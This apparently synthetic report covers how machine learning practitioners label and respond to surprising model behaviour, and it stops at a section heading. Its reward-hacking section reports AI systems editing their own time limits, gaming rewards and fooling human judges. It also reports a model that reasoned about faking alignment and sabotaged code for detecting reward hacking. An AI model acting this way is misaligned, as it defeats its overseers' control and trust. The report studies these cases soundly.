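# How machine learning practitioners classify and respond to surprising model behaviour, and whether training dulls attention to new risks

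## What the question asks and how it can be tested

Machine learning builds software by fitting it to examples instead of writing out its rules by hand. Practitioners, the engineers and researchers who do this work, regularly see a system do something none of them expected. They have to classify what they saw, and the label they choose, such as bug or discovery, affects who looks into it and how hard. Sociologists and psychologists have studied such decisions in laboratory science for decades, while research on machine learning teams is newer. This report asks how practitioners make these decisions. A second question, which depends on the first, is whether training and years in the profession make them less likely to notice, or take seriously, a kind of risk the field has not met before.

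An invented example shows the ordinary form of the problem. A team maintains a model that predicts which hospital patients will return within a month. Every night a script retrains the model and scores it on held-out records, which are not used in training. On Monday the model predicts about 71 percent of them correctly, and on Tuesday about 84 percent. At the morning meeting, someone suggests that the new data export contains a field that hospital staff fill in only after a patient has returned, so the model's input reveals the outcome it is supposed to predict. Practitioners call this data leakage. Someone else suspects a bug in the scoring script, which may be dropping the hard cases. The new data may also be informative and the gain real.

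When a model behaves surprisingly, a team can reasonably suspect a mistake first, because past experience favours mundane explanations. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) describes leakage as a long-recognised leading cause of errors in machine learning applications. *The Prevalence of Errors in Machine Learning Experiments* (2019) audited 49 papers that used machine learning to predict software defects and found errors in 22 of them (about 45 percent), which its authors think is probably an underestimate. The audit used a convenience sample from one research area, so the figure does not transfer to a hospital team.

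Learned systems produce such cases because nobody specified their behaviour in advance. A programmer who writes payroll software knows what it should print for a given salary, and a tester can check the output against that rule. The readmission model has no such rule. Its behaviour came from training, which adjusted a large number of numerical settings until the predictions scored well on past patients. The team often has no specification to check Tuesday's score against, but it can compare the score with Monday's, with published results and with its own sense of what is plausible.

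Ordinary bugs are harder to see for the same reason. *Notes on a New Philosophy of Empirical Science* (2011) gives the example of a program that divides an image into regions. Some faulty lines make it crash, while others make it produce a different division, which an outside reader can hardly recognise as wrong. With language models, the training data may also be unavailable for inspection. *LLMs, Reasoning and Plagiarism* (2026), drawing on earlier work on leakage, argues that in such cases nobody can tell genuine reasoning from memorised examples.

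### Four steps

Somebody on the hospital team has to notice the jump. The team then labels it and either acts on it or doesn't. Each member's habits in noticing, labelling and responding may change over a career. Writers on the subject often don't distinguish between these three steps and the career-long change, although a failure at one can look the same from outside as a failure at another. If the team took no action on Tuesday, perhaps nobody read the log, or everybody read it and called the jump noise, or they called it serious but had a deadline to meet.

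Noticing depends on having an expectation. *Agon* (2026) describes an automated research system made of AI agents. In one case, a robot-control program never touched its target object in 1,280 trial runs, yet every run reported normal completion. The research system did not register anything odd, which the paper attributes to its having no model of what "expected" looked like. A person watching the videos would have seen the fault at once.

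Even an attentive person will miss some anomalies if they look at one case at a time. *Unknown Unknowns* (2026), a paper on machine learning in physics, distinguishes outliers from misspecification. An outlier is a single data point that is rare under the model. Misspecification means that events occur at a different rate than the model predicts, or occur where it predicts none. Each of the hospital model's predictions could look sensible while errors accumulated in one ward.

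These differences limit what any one kind of evidence can show. Incident records mostly document how people responded, while interviews show how they remember classifying the behaviour. To find out what people missed, a researcher has to know that there was something to notice, which usually means planting it.

### Labelling

The sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Elihu Gerson proposed in 1987 that anomalies in scientific work fall into four types: mistakes, artifacts, fraud and discoveries. An artifact is an effect that comes from the method, data or instrument rather than from the thing under study. They treat the label as provisional. A suspected artifact can become an established one, go from unacceptable to acceptable, and gain or lose significance as people find ways to control it.

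Star (1983), in *Scientific theories as going concerns*, followed one anomaly through such changes. British brain researchers of the 1870s held that each mental function has its own place in the brain. They kept meeting patients and laboratory animals that had brain damage but no loss of function, lost a function without visible damage, or lost a function and later regained it. While the theory was new, its supporters played these cases down and often ignored them. Once it was secure, they examined the cases more closely, and by 1906, when the physiologist Charles Sherrington published on the subject, the mismatch counted as a discovery. Later researchers went back to treating it as an acceptable and insignificant artifact. The observation stayed much the same throughout. Star attributes the changes in label to the strength of the theory and the way medicine and physiology had organised their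 work. This is a detailed historical interpretation, but it covers only one case.

Two people can also label the same observation differently at the same time without either being wrong. WashU's *One researcher's artifact is another's result* describes how the anthropologist Talia Dan-Cohen watched a synthetic biology group spend months trying to persuade reviewers that its main result was not an artifact. She and the philosopher Carl Craver then developed a two-part definition of an artifact. Something must disrupt the regular causal link between the observation and its target, and whether the result counts as an artifact also depends on what the researcher wants to know. For example, kidney stones produce sparkles on an ultrasound image. An anatomist would call the sparkles artifacts because there are none in the kidney, while a doctor would read them as a sign of stones. In the hospital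 case, a leak is a nuisance to someone who wants a better predictor but a finding to someone auditing the hospital's data.

Physicists have made part of this sorting routine. *Unknown Unknowns* describes them as first asking whether an anomaly is a random fluctuation, then whether an unmodelled effect of the apparatus or new physics produced it. They apply a strict statistical threshold at the first stage because many anomalies of three and even four standard deviations have vanished with more data. The second stage has no such threshold, and machine learning teams rarely have an agreed one for either stage. *Making Mistakes* (2023) argues that an algorithmic error is itself constructed by computational, psychological, organisational and normative forces. The hospital case doesn't need so strong a claim, because whether the export contains a field from after the patient's return is a matter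 of fact, even if the decision to check is not.

How practitioners label a surprising result matters because the label affects what they do next. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026) reports that an AI agent ran out of memory while testing a method and concluded that the method "doesn't scale". The agent then investigated further and found that the code was building a large matrix it did not need. Once that was replaced, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. If the agent had kept its first label, the sensible step would have been to drop a method that only needed a line of code fixed.

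### Responding

*The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993), a report on science teaching, lists seven ways people can respond to data that conflict with a theory they hold. The responses differ in whether the person believes the data, offers an explanation for them, and changes the theory. The last column of the table below applies the list to the hospital team, supposing its members believed these records could never support a score much above 71 percent.

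| Response | Believes the data? | Explains? | Changes the theory? | On Tuesday morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | No | No | No | An engineer sees the score and carries on |
| Reject | No | Yes | No | "The scoring script is broken" |
| Exclude | Yes, or undecided | No | No | "That is the data team's business" |
| Hold in abeyance | Yes | Not yet | No | A ticket for next month |
| Reinterpret | Yes | Yes | No | "This week's patients were easier" |
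| Make a peripheral change | Yes | Yes | At the edges | "The limit does not hold for surgical patients" |
| Change the theory | Yes | Yes | At the core | "The records hold more than we thought" |

Chinn and Brewer (1998) later tested the list in *An Empirical-Test of a Taxonomy of Responses to Anomalous Data in Science*. Their results generally supported it, and they added an eighth response, professing uncertainty about whether the data are valid.

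People often reject data even when the data are good. Chinn and Brewer cite a study of undergraduates in a chemistry laboratory whose measurements were correct but contradicted what they believed. Forty-five percent of the students said the data were wrong, and nearly half of those gave only a vague explanation or none. In another experiment they cite, people trying to discover a rule were told that one result in five might be wrong, and they often decided that the results contradicting their guess were the wrong ones. Machine learning practitioners routinely work in a similar situation, knowing that some of their results may be wrong.

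The 1993 report claims that scientists, other adults and schoolchildren respond in fundamentally the same ways. If so, professional training does not eliminate any type of response. But the report's evidence is a set of well-chosen examples, which cannot show how often each group responds in each way. The report also comes from the classroom, where the teacher knows the right answer and wants students to change their theories. Nobody at the morning meeting knows the right answer, and given the record of leaks and bugs, it is good practice to reject the 84 percent until someone has checked the data. Counting theory-preserving responses therefore would not show whether training dulls attention to new risks.

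The scheme also assumes there is a theory that the data could contradict, but many laboratory problems never call a theory into question. Woo and Walsh (2025) argue that technical failures in producing data, such as problems with preparing samples or running instruments, can occur before any revision of theory and independently of it. A training run can likewise crash without casting doubt on any theory.

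### Kuhn on training and anomaly

The best-known claim about training and anomalies comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn. Kuhn argued that professional education narrows what scientists look at and makes them resist changes to their framework. But he also argued that it makes anomalies visible, because only someone who knows precisely what to expect can recognise that something has gone wrong.

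Past work offers some support for each side. In *Psychological Responses to Anomalous Data*, Chinn and Brewer (1992) retell the story that hot water can freeze faster than cold, a claim scientists knew from Aristotle, Bacon and Descartes. It disappeared from the scientific literature after the development of thermodynamics, until a Tanzanian high school student rediscovered it. The story illustrates narrowing, but it doesn't show how common narrowing is, because nobody collects the cases in which the student was wrong. On the other side, Trickett, Trafton and Schunn cite historical work by Kulkarni and Simon in which some famous scientists made important discoveries by deliberately attending to surprising results. Their summary of the wider literature is mixed, with some studies finding that scientists favour evidence for what they already believe.

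Both halves of Kuhn's claim can be true of the same person. An engineer who has seen fifty leaks will recognise the next one from the shape of a curve, but that experience may also lead them to mistake something unfamiliar for a leak. One possible mechanism is that training teaches people a great deal about how experiments should run, and Chinn and Brewer suggested in 1992 that such background knowledge gives people grounds for rejecting data.

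### Sensitivity and criterion

"Reduced sensitivity" might mean that a person can no longer tell a real problem from a harmless oddity, or that they can still tell the difference but want more evidence before speaking up. Signal detection theory has a separate measure for each.

Show someone a series of cases, some containing a real problem and some only a harmless oddity, and ask each time whether to raise an alarm. The hit rate H is the share of real problems that the person flags. The false-alarm rate F is the share of harmless cases that the person flags. The function z, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then:

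d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Signal detection theory assumes that each case leaves an impression of some strength on the person judging it. The strengths vary around one average for harmless cases and a higher average for real problems, with the same spread. Sensitivity (d′) is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The person raises an alarm when the impression is stronger than a threshold. The criterion (c) is the position of that threshold relative to the midpoint between the averages, so a positive c means the person is reluctant to raise an alarm.

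In an invented example, a novice flags 60 percent of real problems and 40 percent of harmless oddities, which gives d′ ≈ 0.51 and c = 0. A trained engineer flags 50 percent of the real problems and 7 percent of the harmless oddities, which gives d′ ≈ 1.48 and c ≈ 0.74. The engineer misses more real problems than the novice but is much better at telling the two apart. Given 100 real problems and 300 oddities, the novice raises 180 alarms, of which 60 are genuine, and the engineer raises 71, of which 50 are. If the engineer lowered the threshold to c = 0 at a manager's request, the same d′ would yield about 77 percent hits and 23 percent false alarms, better than the novice on both counts. Such a request can move the criterion c, but it cannot restore a person's lost ability to tell real problems from harmless oddities.

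A high criterion is also sometimes correct. Chinn and Brewer quote the physicist Richard Muller as writing that scientists who dismiss every claim of a great new discovery out of hand will be right 95 percent of the time. When real problems are rare and both kinds of error are equally bad, a reluctant observer makes fewer errors. The invented engineer's threshold is then the best one if harmless cases outnumber real problems by about three to one. If a miss could injure patients while a false alarm wastes an afternoon, the threshold is far too high, and the engineer's silence does harm even though the engineer's sensitivity has not fallen.

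Dulling in the strict sense would be a fall in d′ for new kinds of problem. An average across all problems can hide such a fall. Suppose the same engineer remains excellent at detecting familiar faults but flags only 15 percent of unfamiliar problems, and still flags 7 percent of harmless cases. The engineer's d′ for the unfamiliar problems is about 0.44, slightly below the novice's overall figure. A fair test would compare the engineer and the novice on the same unfamiliar problems. It would also include equally unfamiliar harmless cases, because otherwise someone who flags everything strange would seem good at spotting problems.

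*InquiTree* (2026) comes close to this design, but tests AI agents. It planted plausible but false results in a simulated course of research and counted a success when an agent repeated the study immediately afterwards. It also recorded how often each agent repeated studies overall, so that general caution would not be mistaken for detection. Finally, it presented the false results in isolation and asked the agents whether each was scientifically valid. This helps to distinguish agents that cannot recognise a bad result from those that can but fail to do so during a task. Researchers could take the same three measurements with human engineers.

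Researchers can sort warnings about planted faults into hits and false alarms because they know the right answers, but they can't yet do this for a risk that has never materialised. A survey can show that practitioners worry less about such a risk than other people do, but that alone doesn't show which group is better at telling real risks from false alarms.

### Rival explanations

If experienced practitioners flag fewer risks of a new kind than outsiders do, one possible explanation is socialisation, which is the concern behind the worry about training. As people learn the profession's habits and vocabulary, they absorb its sense of what matters. Selection would produce the same gap without training changing anybody, since people who find such risks implausible may be more likely to enter the field, and those who find them alarming may leave it. A single survey cannot separate the two explanations.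 A study that follows people from their first day could, because selection at entry would show up before any training, but it would also have to keep track of those who quit.

Habituation is a different process. An engineer whose monitoring system has sent two hundred false warnings will be slow to open the next one, as would someone in any other job with an unreliable alarm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan uses "normalisation of deviance" to describe a related process in which groups gradually come to accept what they once treated as a warning. Habituation should depend more on how many false alarms a person has met than on years of training, and it should first affect the criterion, which is how much evidence the person needs before responding. If a team repairs its alarms and attention recovers, professional training probably didn't cause the inattention.

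Pressure from an employer can change what people say without changing what they perceive. Comparing confidential answers with answers that a manager will read would reveal some of this effect. *Managing Laboratory Work through Skepticism* (Owen-Smith, 2001) shows how such pressure can work without anyone giving an order. Owen-Smith spent 11 months in a 26-person university neuroscience laboratory and observed 23 of its meetings. Scientists there used critical questioning to check results, and senior scientists also used it to keep control of junior ones. Junior scientists differed in how well they could resist a senior's verdict on their findings. Funding also affected their independence. A postdoctoral researcher with his own fellowship said he could choose what he worked on because the laboratory did not pay him.

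## The words the field has for unexpected behaviour

Research papers are the easiest place to see how machine learning practitioners classify surprising behaviour, because authors have to name it to write about it. Their labels are narrower than Star and Gerson's four types of anomaly, and most have a customary response. The table below describes the typical usage of eight common labels, though usage varies between teams. The column on responsibility reflects custom more than any rule.

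| Label | What it says happened | Who should deal with it | Usual remedy | What closes the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug | The code does something its author did not intend | Whoever maintains the code | Correct the code and rerun it | The program passes its tests |
| Overfitting | The model learned details of its training data that do not hold for new data | The person training the model | More data, a simpler model or a shorter training run | Scores on new data come close to scores on training data |
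| Spurious correlation | The model relies on a pattern it should not use | Model developers and whoever assembled the data | Rebalance the data, or train so that the pattern stops helping | Accuracy holds when the pattern is absent or reversed |
| Adversarial example | A tiny deliberate change to an input flips the model's answer | Robustness and security researchers | Train the model on altered inputs | The model withstands known attacks, until someone finds a stronger one |
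| Hallucination | A language model wrote fluent text that is false or lacks support | The product team, and often the user | Supply source documents, check the output | Errors fall to a rate the product can tolerate |
| Reward hacking | The model scored well without doing the intended task | Whoever designed the reward or the training environment | Rewrite the reward or close the loophole | The exploit stops appearing |
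| Emergent ability | A large model can do something smaller ones could not | Researchers who study scaling and evaluation | None; they measure it and try to predict the next one | The jump also appears under other measures |
| Misalignment | The model pursues ends or uses means that nobody intended | A safety or alignment team | Further training, monitoring, limits on use | No agreed test |

The last column varies the most. An engineer can close a bug in an afternoon, but the field has no agreed way to close a case of misalignment. A team with a deadline therefore has some reason to prefer the label "bug" when both seem to fit.

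Several of these terms often fit the same incident. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes one involving The AI Scientist, a system that proposes machine learning experiments, runs them and writes up the results. Its builders had given it two hours to run each piece of code. When one experiment hit the limit, the system edited its own script to allow more time instead of speeding up the slow code. An engineer could call this a bug, since the system could edit the file that set the limit. It also resembles reward hacking, because the system got round a constraint on the task. A safety researcher might call it misalignment and ask what the system would do with a more important limit. The builders said such attempts were easy to spot and patch, but also wondered what a more devious agent might try.

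"Emergent ability" is the only label in the table that usually describes something welcome, but it too can describe an artifact. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many sudden jumps in performance come from how researchers score the answers. If a sum earns credit only when every digit is right, scores can stay near zero while accuracy on each digit steadily improves, and then rise sharply. With partial credit, the same models improve smoothly. The jump is still real for people who use the larger model, because it gets sums right that smaller models got wrong.

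### Spurious correlations

In statistics, a correlation is spurious when two things vary together although neither causes the other, either by chance or because a third thing drives both. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2026) examines whether machine learning researchers use the term that way. Bell and Wang searched a database of research papers for "spurious correlation", "spurious feature" and "shortcut" and found 713 papers. From a random sample of 200, they kept 49 relevant papers and added 16 that those papers often cited. They each coded these 65 papers independently, then agreed on a shared codebook. With an assistant, they applied it to the rest of the search results, which brought the total to 287 papers.

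Only 12 of the 287 papers relied on the causal definition. The rest assessed correlations by their practical effects, and Bell and Wang sort these assessments into four "pragmatic frames". A paper could fall under more than one frame. Bell and Wang illustrate the frames with a 2018 study of a model trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from three American hospitals. The model had learned to use a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, because both the token's position and the prevalence of pneumonia differed between hospitals.

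| Frame | Papers | What is wrong with the X-ray model |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisability | 126 (44%) | It may fail on scans from other hospitals |
| Relevance | 104 (36%) | The token has no bearing on the task |
| Harmfulness | 80 (28%) | Patients may come to harm from a wrong diagnosis |
| Human-likeness | 53 (18%) | No physician would make the diagnosis this way |
| Causal definition | 12 (4%) | The token and the disease have no causal link |

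All five complaints apply to the X-ray model, but in other cases only some do, so it matters which one a researcher has in mind. Online abuse disproportionately targets minority groups, so a comment that mentions such a group is more likely to be toxic. This pattern is stable, and a researcher concerned only with generalisability may see nothing to fix in a filter that learns it. But the filter will also flag innocent comments in which people say that they are gay, which makes the pattern spurious under the harmfulness frame. A popular dataset of celebrity faces is nearly the reverse case. About 95 percent of the blond people in it are women, so a model that classifies hair colour tends to use gender as a clue. Researchers call this spurious because gender is a protected attribute, although Bell and Wang think it unlikely to do much harm.

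Judging models by how human-like they are identifies a different set of cases. Many image classifiers recognise animals by the texture of their fur, while people rely more on shape. Critics can say such a classifier has failed to learn object recognition as humans understand it, even when its answers are correct. Bell and Wang point out that other researchers want systems that outperform humans or avoid human biases, and demanding human-like reasoning is in tension with that aim.

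Applying any of these frames requires a further decision. What counts as relevant depends on the task. In one standard image collection, a picture of a man holding a fish is labelled only with the name of the fish, so the man counts as background. No correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, so researchers judging generalisability must choose which new conditions matter. For example, a pattern that still holds in another city may fail on another continent.

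Researchers may also choose different repairs depending on the frame. Someone who objects to the token as irrelevant could crop it out of the X-rays. A researcher worried about generalisability would more likely collect scans from a fourth hospital, and might discover that the model fails there for a reason unrelated to the token. Bell and Wang argue that a frame guides what evidence and responses researchers consider appropriate. As they acknowledge, their evidence comes from published papers, so it shows how researchers justify their work to readers rather than what happened in the laboratory. Their finding that four frames were enough for the full set also deserves some caution, because they had already built the codebook around those four, although they did look for others.

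They observe that researchers typically investigate a spurious correlation only when the model fails on the test data. If the test images have the same tokens in the same corners as the training images, the model scores well and nobody has a reason to call the correlation spurious.

### Hallucination

"Hallucination" came to machine learning from psychiatry, where it means a vivid perception without an external stimulus. According to *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022), the most inclusive and standard definition for language systems is generated content that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source provided. The survey justifies the borrowing by likening hallucinated text to a vivid perception, since the text reads as fluent and well grounded and a reader can't easily tell it from the rest.

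That definition suits a program that summarises a news article, because a checker can compare the summary with the article. It suits a chatbot less well, because someone who asks for the population of Lyon provides no source, and the checker has to compare the answer with the facts. The two standards can conflict. A summary that adds a correct date the article never mentioned is true but unfaithful to its source. The survey notes that definitions vary between tasks.

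Later reviews found even more variation in how "hallucination" is used. *AI Hallucinations* (2024) searched fourteen databases for definitions in the autumn of 2023 and found no consistent usage. Narayanan Venkit and colleagues (2024) audited 103 publications in natural language processing and surveyed 171 practitioners, and they too found no agreement on what the term means. According to *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026), the audit also documented a gap between researchers' definitions and the experience of the people affected.

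Hicks and colleagues (2024) object to the metaphor of "hallucination" because, they argue, a language model does not misperceive anything and is simply indifferent to truth. Better documents should largely fix the problem if the model only lacks good information. But if Hicks and colleagues are right, a model with excellent documents may still produce false statements, and someone has to keep checking them.

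Loose definitions also make measurements hard to compare. If one team counts every statement missing from the source and another counts only false ones, the first will report a higher hallucination rate for the same model, and a manager who sees both numbers may conclude that the second team has the better product. The audit found disagreement about the definition among practitioners as well as in papers, but its survey doesn't show what practitioners do when they meet a false answer.

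### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing an image too slightly for a person to notice. They searched for the smallest change to the pixels that would do this, and found one for every image they tried. The altered images often fooled other networks too, including some trained on different data, which would be hard to explain if each network had its own random flaws. The title presented this result, and another about how individual units represent information, as curiosities about neural networks.

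Within a few years, researchers were treating the networks' vulnerability to slightly altered images as a defect and competing to repair it. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argued that the networks behave too much like linear models, in which thousands of tiny pixel changes can add up to a large change in the output. It rejected overfitting and the networks' extreme complexity as explanations. The paper also gave a fast way to generate altered images, which made it practical to train on them. In one experiment on handwritten digits, this training cut the error rate on altered images from 89.4 to 17.9 percent.

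Other researchers proposed many more defences, and attackers broke most of them. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences that a leading conference had just accepted. Seven relied on making it hard for an attacker to calculate which way to change the image. The researchers got round this and defeated six completely and one partly.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) gave the phenomenon a different status in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They treat a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. With two classes labelled y = −1 and y = +1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

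E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0

It is robustly useful if it still agrees when an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each input:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0

Some features could help a model classify ordinary images but also be open to manipulation by an attacker. Training a network only for accuracy favours the use of such features.

To test whether such features exist, the team altered ordinary photographs slightly so that a trained network would assign each one to a different, randomly chosen class. They then labelled each photograph with that class, so a slightly altered dog might be labelled "cat". To a person, the photographs look mislabelled. The team trained a new network on only these images and tested it on normal, correctly labelled photographs. It got about 63 percent right, while guessing among the ten classes would get about 10 percent. The invisible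 alterations must have contained information that helps distinguish cats from dogs in normal photographs.

On this account, the network made no mistake at the task it was trained for, which was to predict labels. It becomes vulnerable because people expect it to rely on things they can see. In Bell and Wang's terms, Ilyas and colleagues moved the problem towards human-likeness. Their evidence for useful, fragile features is strong, but it does not show that every adversarial example works through them. In a published discussion of the paper that same year, Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that carried no useful information about the class they imitated. A network trained on those learned nothing that helped on normal photographs, so at least some adversarial examples are bugs rather than useful features.

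The new account led to research that would have made little sense under the old one. If training against attacks stops a network from using fragile features, the features it still uses might be closer to what people see. Several groups, including members of the same team, used networks trained this way to generate images and as starting points for other tasks. Meanwhile, researchers kept building attacks and defences, and training on altered images remained a standard defence.

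The papers cannot establish that the change of label led to the new research. The 2019 paper introduced a new name and a new experiment together, and the experiment alone might have changed what people worked on. The researchers may also have chosen the title after deciding what to work on next. Star's history of brain research has the same difficulty, since the status of the anomaly changed along with the strength of the theory.

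### Reward hacking

For a long time, researchers mostly passed on stories of reward hacking by word of mouth. In *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues published the first collection they knew of. Digital evolution generates many candidate designs, keeps those with the best scores, varies them and repeats. In a well-known experiment from the 1990s, Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures to move fast. Some evolved to be tall and rigid, and covered a long horizontal distance by falling over instead of walking.

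The organisers asked for stories on the field's mailing lists and chose 32 from 90 submissions. They gave several reasons why most had never appeared in print. When a program exploits a flaw, the experiment has usually failed to answer the researcher's question, so the episode feels like a frustrating distraction, and the team fixes the bug and runs the experiment again. Surprise is also subjective, and scientists tend to write papers in an objective style. Researchers instead passed the stories on as jokes in talks and conversations, where details easily got lost.

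*AI Finds A Way*, a sequel published in August 2026, extends the 2018 collection across machine learning. It contains 26 accounts from the work of over 100 researchers. Sixteen are new accounts by the scientists involved, and the rest come from interviews, papers and other public sources. Dharna and colleagues report that researchers still mostly share such cases informally, as cautionary tales or amusing anecdotes. Their introduction doesn't explain this habit, so the 2018 collection remains the better source on its causes. Both collections rely on what researchers chose to submit or publish, and both groups of editors picked the best stories, so neither can show how often reward hacking happens.

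The 2018 collection and its 2026 sequel have much in common, including Joel Lehman and Jeff Clune as authors, but they present similar behaviour differently. The 2018 collection has a category for cases in which evolution finds flaws in the software, called "unintended debugging", which makes the behaviour sound almost like a service to the programmer. The closest category in the sequel is "exploiting environmental weaknesses". Lehman and colleagues stressed what the 2018 stories could teach engineers and biologists, while the sequel stresses that developers cannot guarantee safe deployment if AI systems get round their guardrails.

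The shift was gradual. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) listed reward hacking among five research problems two years before the first collection. That same year, OpenAI researchers described an agent that learned to play a boat-racing game called CoastRunners. They rewarded it with the game's own score, assuming that a high score would mean finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished, yet scored on average 20 percent more than human players. The researchers had rewarded a convenient substitute for what they wanted, and the same mistake is also possible in systems that control machinery, though people still tell the story for laughs. By 2026, investigators were naming reward hacking as a cause of real incidents.

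Some of the later cases involve the people who judge the system. In one experiment, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects by asking people which of two video clips looked better. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers closed the loophole by adding visual cues that helped the judges estimate depth.

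The sequel also shows that the remedy sometimes decides the label, the reverse of the order in the table at the start of this section. Dharna and colleagues divide reward hacking into flaws in the reward and flaws in the environment, and they admit that the line between them is fuzzy. In one case, researchers trained agents to fight battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Rewards rose, and the team thought training was going well until they watched the agents play. The agents were running out of the area they controlled, which made the game's competent built-in AI take over and fight for them. The team changed how the boundary of that area worked, so the case is listed under environmental flaws. Dharna and colleagues say they would have filed it under flawed rewards if the team had penalised the agents for the handover.

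The same collection includes surprises that turned out to be discoveries. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program to search for quantum optics experiments. He calculated that the equipment he allowed it to use could produce at most nine dimensions of entanglement, a kind of correlation between particles. A week later the program had found ten. After several days of discussion, he and his doctoral adviser worked out that it had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know. No one had connected the technique with entanglement before, and it led to new research. When the Go program AlphaGo played its famous 37th move in a 2016 match, some players at first thought the operator had made a mistake.

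In a third case, an AI controller for an experimental fusion reactor kept the plasma stable by using magnetic coils meant for another purpose. The new strategy impressed the physicists, but they asked the team never to use it again because the strain might break the machine. In cases like these, people with domain knowledge had to decide whether to celebrate or intervene, because the score didn't show which response was right.

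A study from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, changed what reward hacking might imply. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) started with a pretrained language model and gave it information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as ending the test program early with a code that signals success. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behaviour. They used real training tasks that they knew were vulnerable to such tricks, and the model learned to cheat, as expected.

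At about the same point in training, the model began to behave badly on tests unrelated to cheating. When the researchers asked about its goals, half of its responses contained reasoning about appearing aligned while hiding other aims. They also asked it to help write code for detecting reward hacking, and it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. Standard safety training on chat conversations made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent on longer tasks.

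The researchers chose vulnerable tasks and taught the model about the tricks, so these figures are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in ordinary training. They do show that it can arise from a realistic source. Practitioners usually consider the problem solved when they patch an exploit and it disappears. The patch stops the cheating, but this result suggests they may also need to test whether the earlier training changed the model's behaviour elsewhere.

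One remedy was to describe the cheating differently, by telling the model during training that exploiting the tests was acceptable in this setting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its misaligned behaviour on other tests fell by 75 to 90 percent. The researchers think that models learn from ordinary text to associate cheating with other bad conduct, and that giving permission breaks the association.

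### What the names presume

In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI programmers for using what he called wishful mnemonics. They would name a procedure "UNDERSTAND" before anyone had shown that it understood anything, then believe that it did because of the name. He advised giving the procedure a meaningless name such as G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it implemented some part of understanding. He also thought the grand name of the General Problem Solver, an early AI program, had caused needless excitement.

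McDermott was writing about programs that researchers hoped would succeed, but labels for failures can carry just as many assumptions. "Hallucination" suggests that the model normally perceives. "Reward hacking" sounds like deliberate cheating, although Dharna and colleagues write that one group of game-playing agents did not know their behaviour was undesirable. Even a less dramatic term such as "bug" implies that the cause lies in the code and that correcting the code will fix the problem. Both assumptions would be wrong for a model that has picked up a harmful habit from its training data.

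Part of McDermott's complaint is that names mislead the people who use them. Papers are poor evidence for this, because a reader can't see what an author would have done under a different label. The Anthropic researchers were able to compare models trained with and without permission to cheat. A comparable study of engineers would show two groups the same log of odd behaviour, describe it as a bug to one group and as misalignment to the other, and record what each group did next.

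The usual defence of shared names is that a field needs them to collect cases. *AI Finds A Way* gives an example. Sims's falling creatures came from an evolutionary method, and reinforcement learning later produced similar tricks. A six-legged robot trained by another evolutionary method flipped over and moved without using its feet. A simulated humanoid trained with reinforcement learning slid along on its hips when researchers removed the rule that ended a trial after a fall. Each team alone could have dismissed its case as a quirk of its software. By grouping the cases under one heading, Dharna and colleagues could conclude that reward hacking is not specific to any one training method.

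However, searching for a shared term can also return unrelated papers. Bell and Wang discarded about three quarters of their first 200 search results, some because "shortcut" also names a harmless part of a network's design. *AI Hallucinations* excluded papers on "face hallucination", an older computer vision term for deliberately inventing plausible detail to fill in blurred pictures of faces.

The defence also answers only part of McDermott's complaint. Collecting cases requires a common name, but a plain one would do. Victoria Krakovna, who co-wrote *AI Finds A Way*, has long kept a public list of such cases under the name "specification gaming", which Dharna and colleagues treat as a synonym for reward hacking. That name at least points to what the designers wrote down. Bell and Wang also support consistent naming, arguing that inconsistent language about spurious correlations may affect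 how research communities organise their response to them.

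## Interviews and fieldwork with practitioners

Published papers show how researchers justify to readers the labels they give surprising behaviour, but most everyday work never leads to a paper. Several research groups have interviewed engineers to learn what happens in that work. Many of these engineers maintain models in commercial products, where a surprising output is more likely to lead to a support ticket than a paper.

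For *Operationalizing Machine Learning*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 18 engineers responsible for deployed models in products ranging from chatbots to self-driving cars. The video interviews lasted 45 to 75 minutes and took place during the 2021–2022 academic year. The questions were open-ended, and some covered how the engineers respond when a deployed model goes wrong. The same team later published a fuller analysis of these interviews in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* (Shankar, Garcia and colleagues, 2024), so the two papers count as one body of evidence.

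In interviews, engineers can describe an alert they dismissed only if they remember it, and they can't describe a fault they never noticed. The samples are also small, and researchers often recruited participants through their own professional networks. Shankar and colleagues did not ask specifically about risk or fairness, so silence on those subjects doesn't show that participants ignore them.

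### Unique bugs with familiar symptoms

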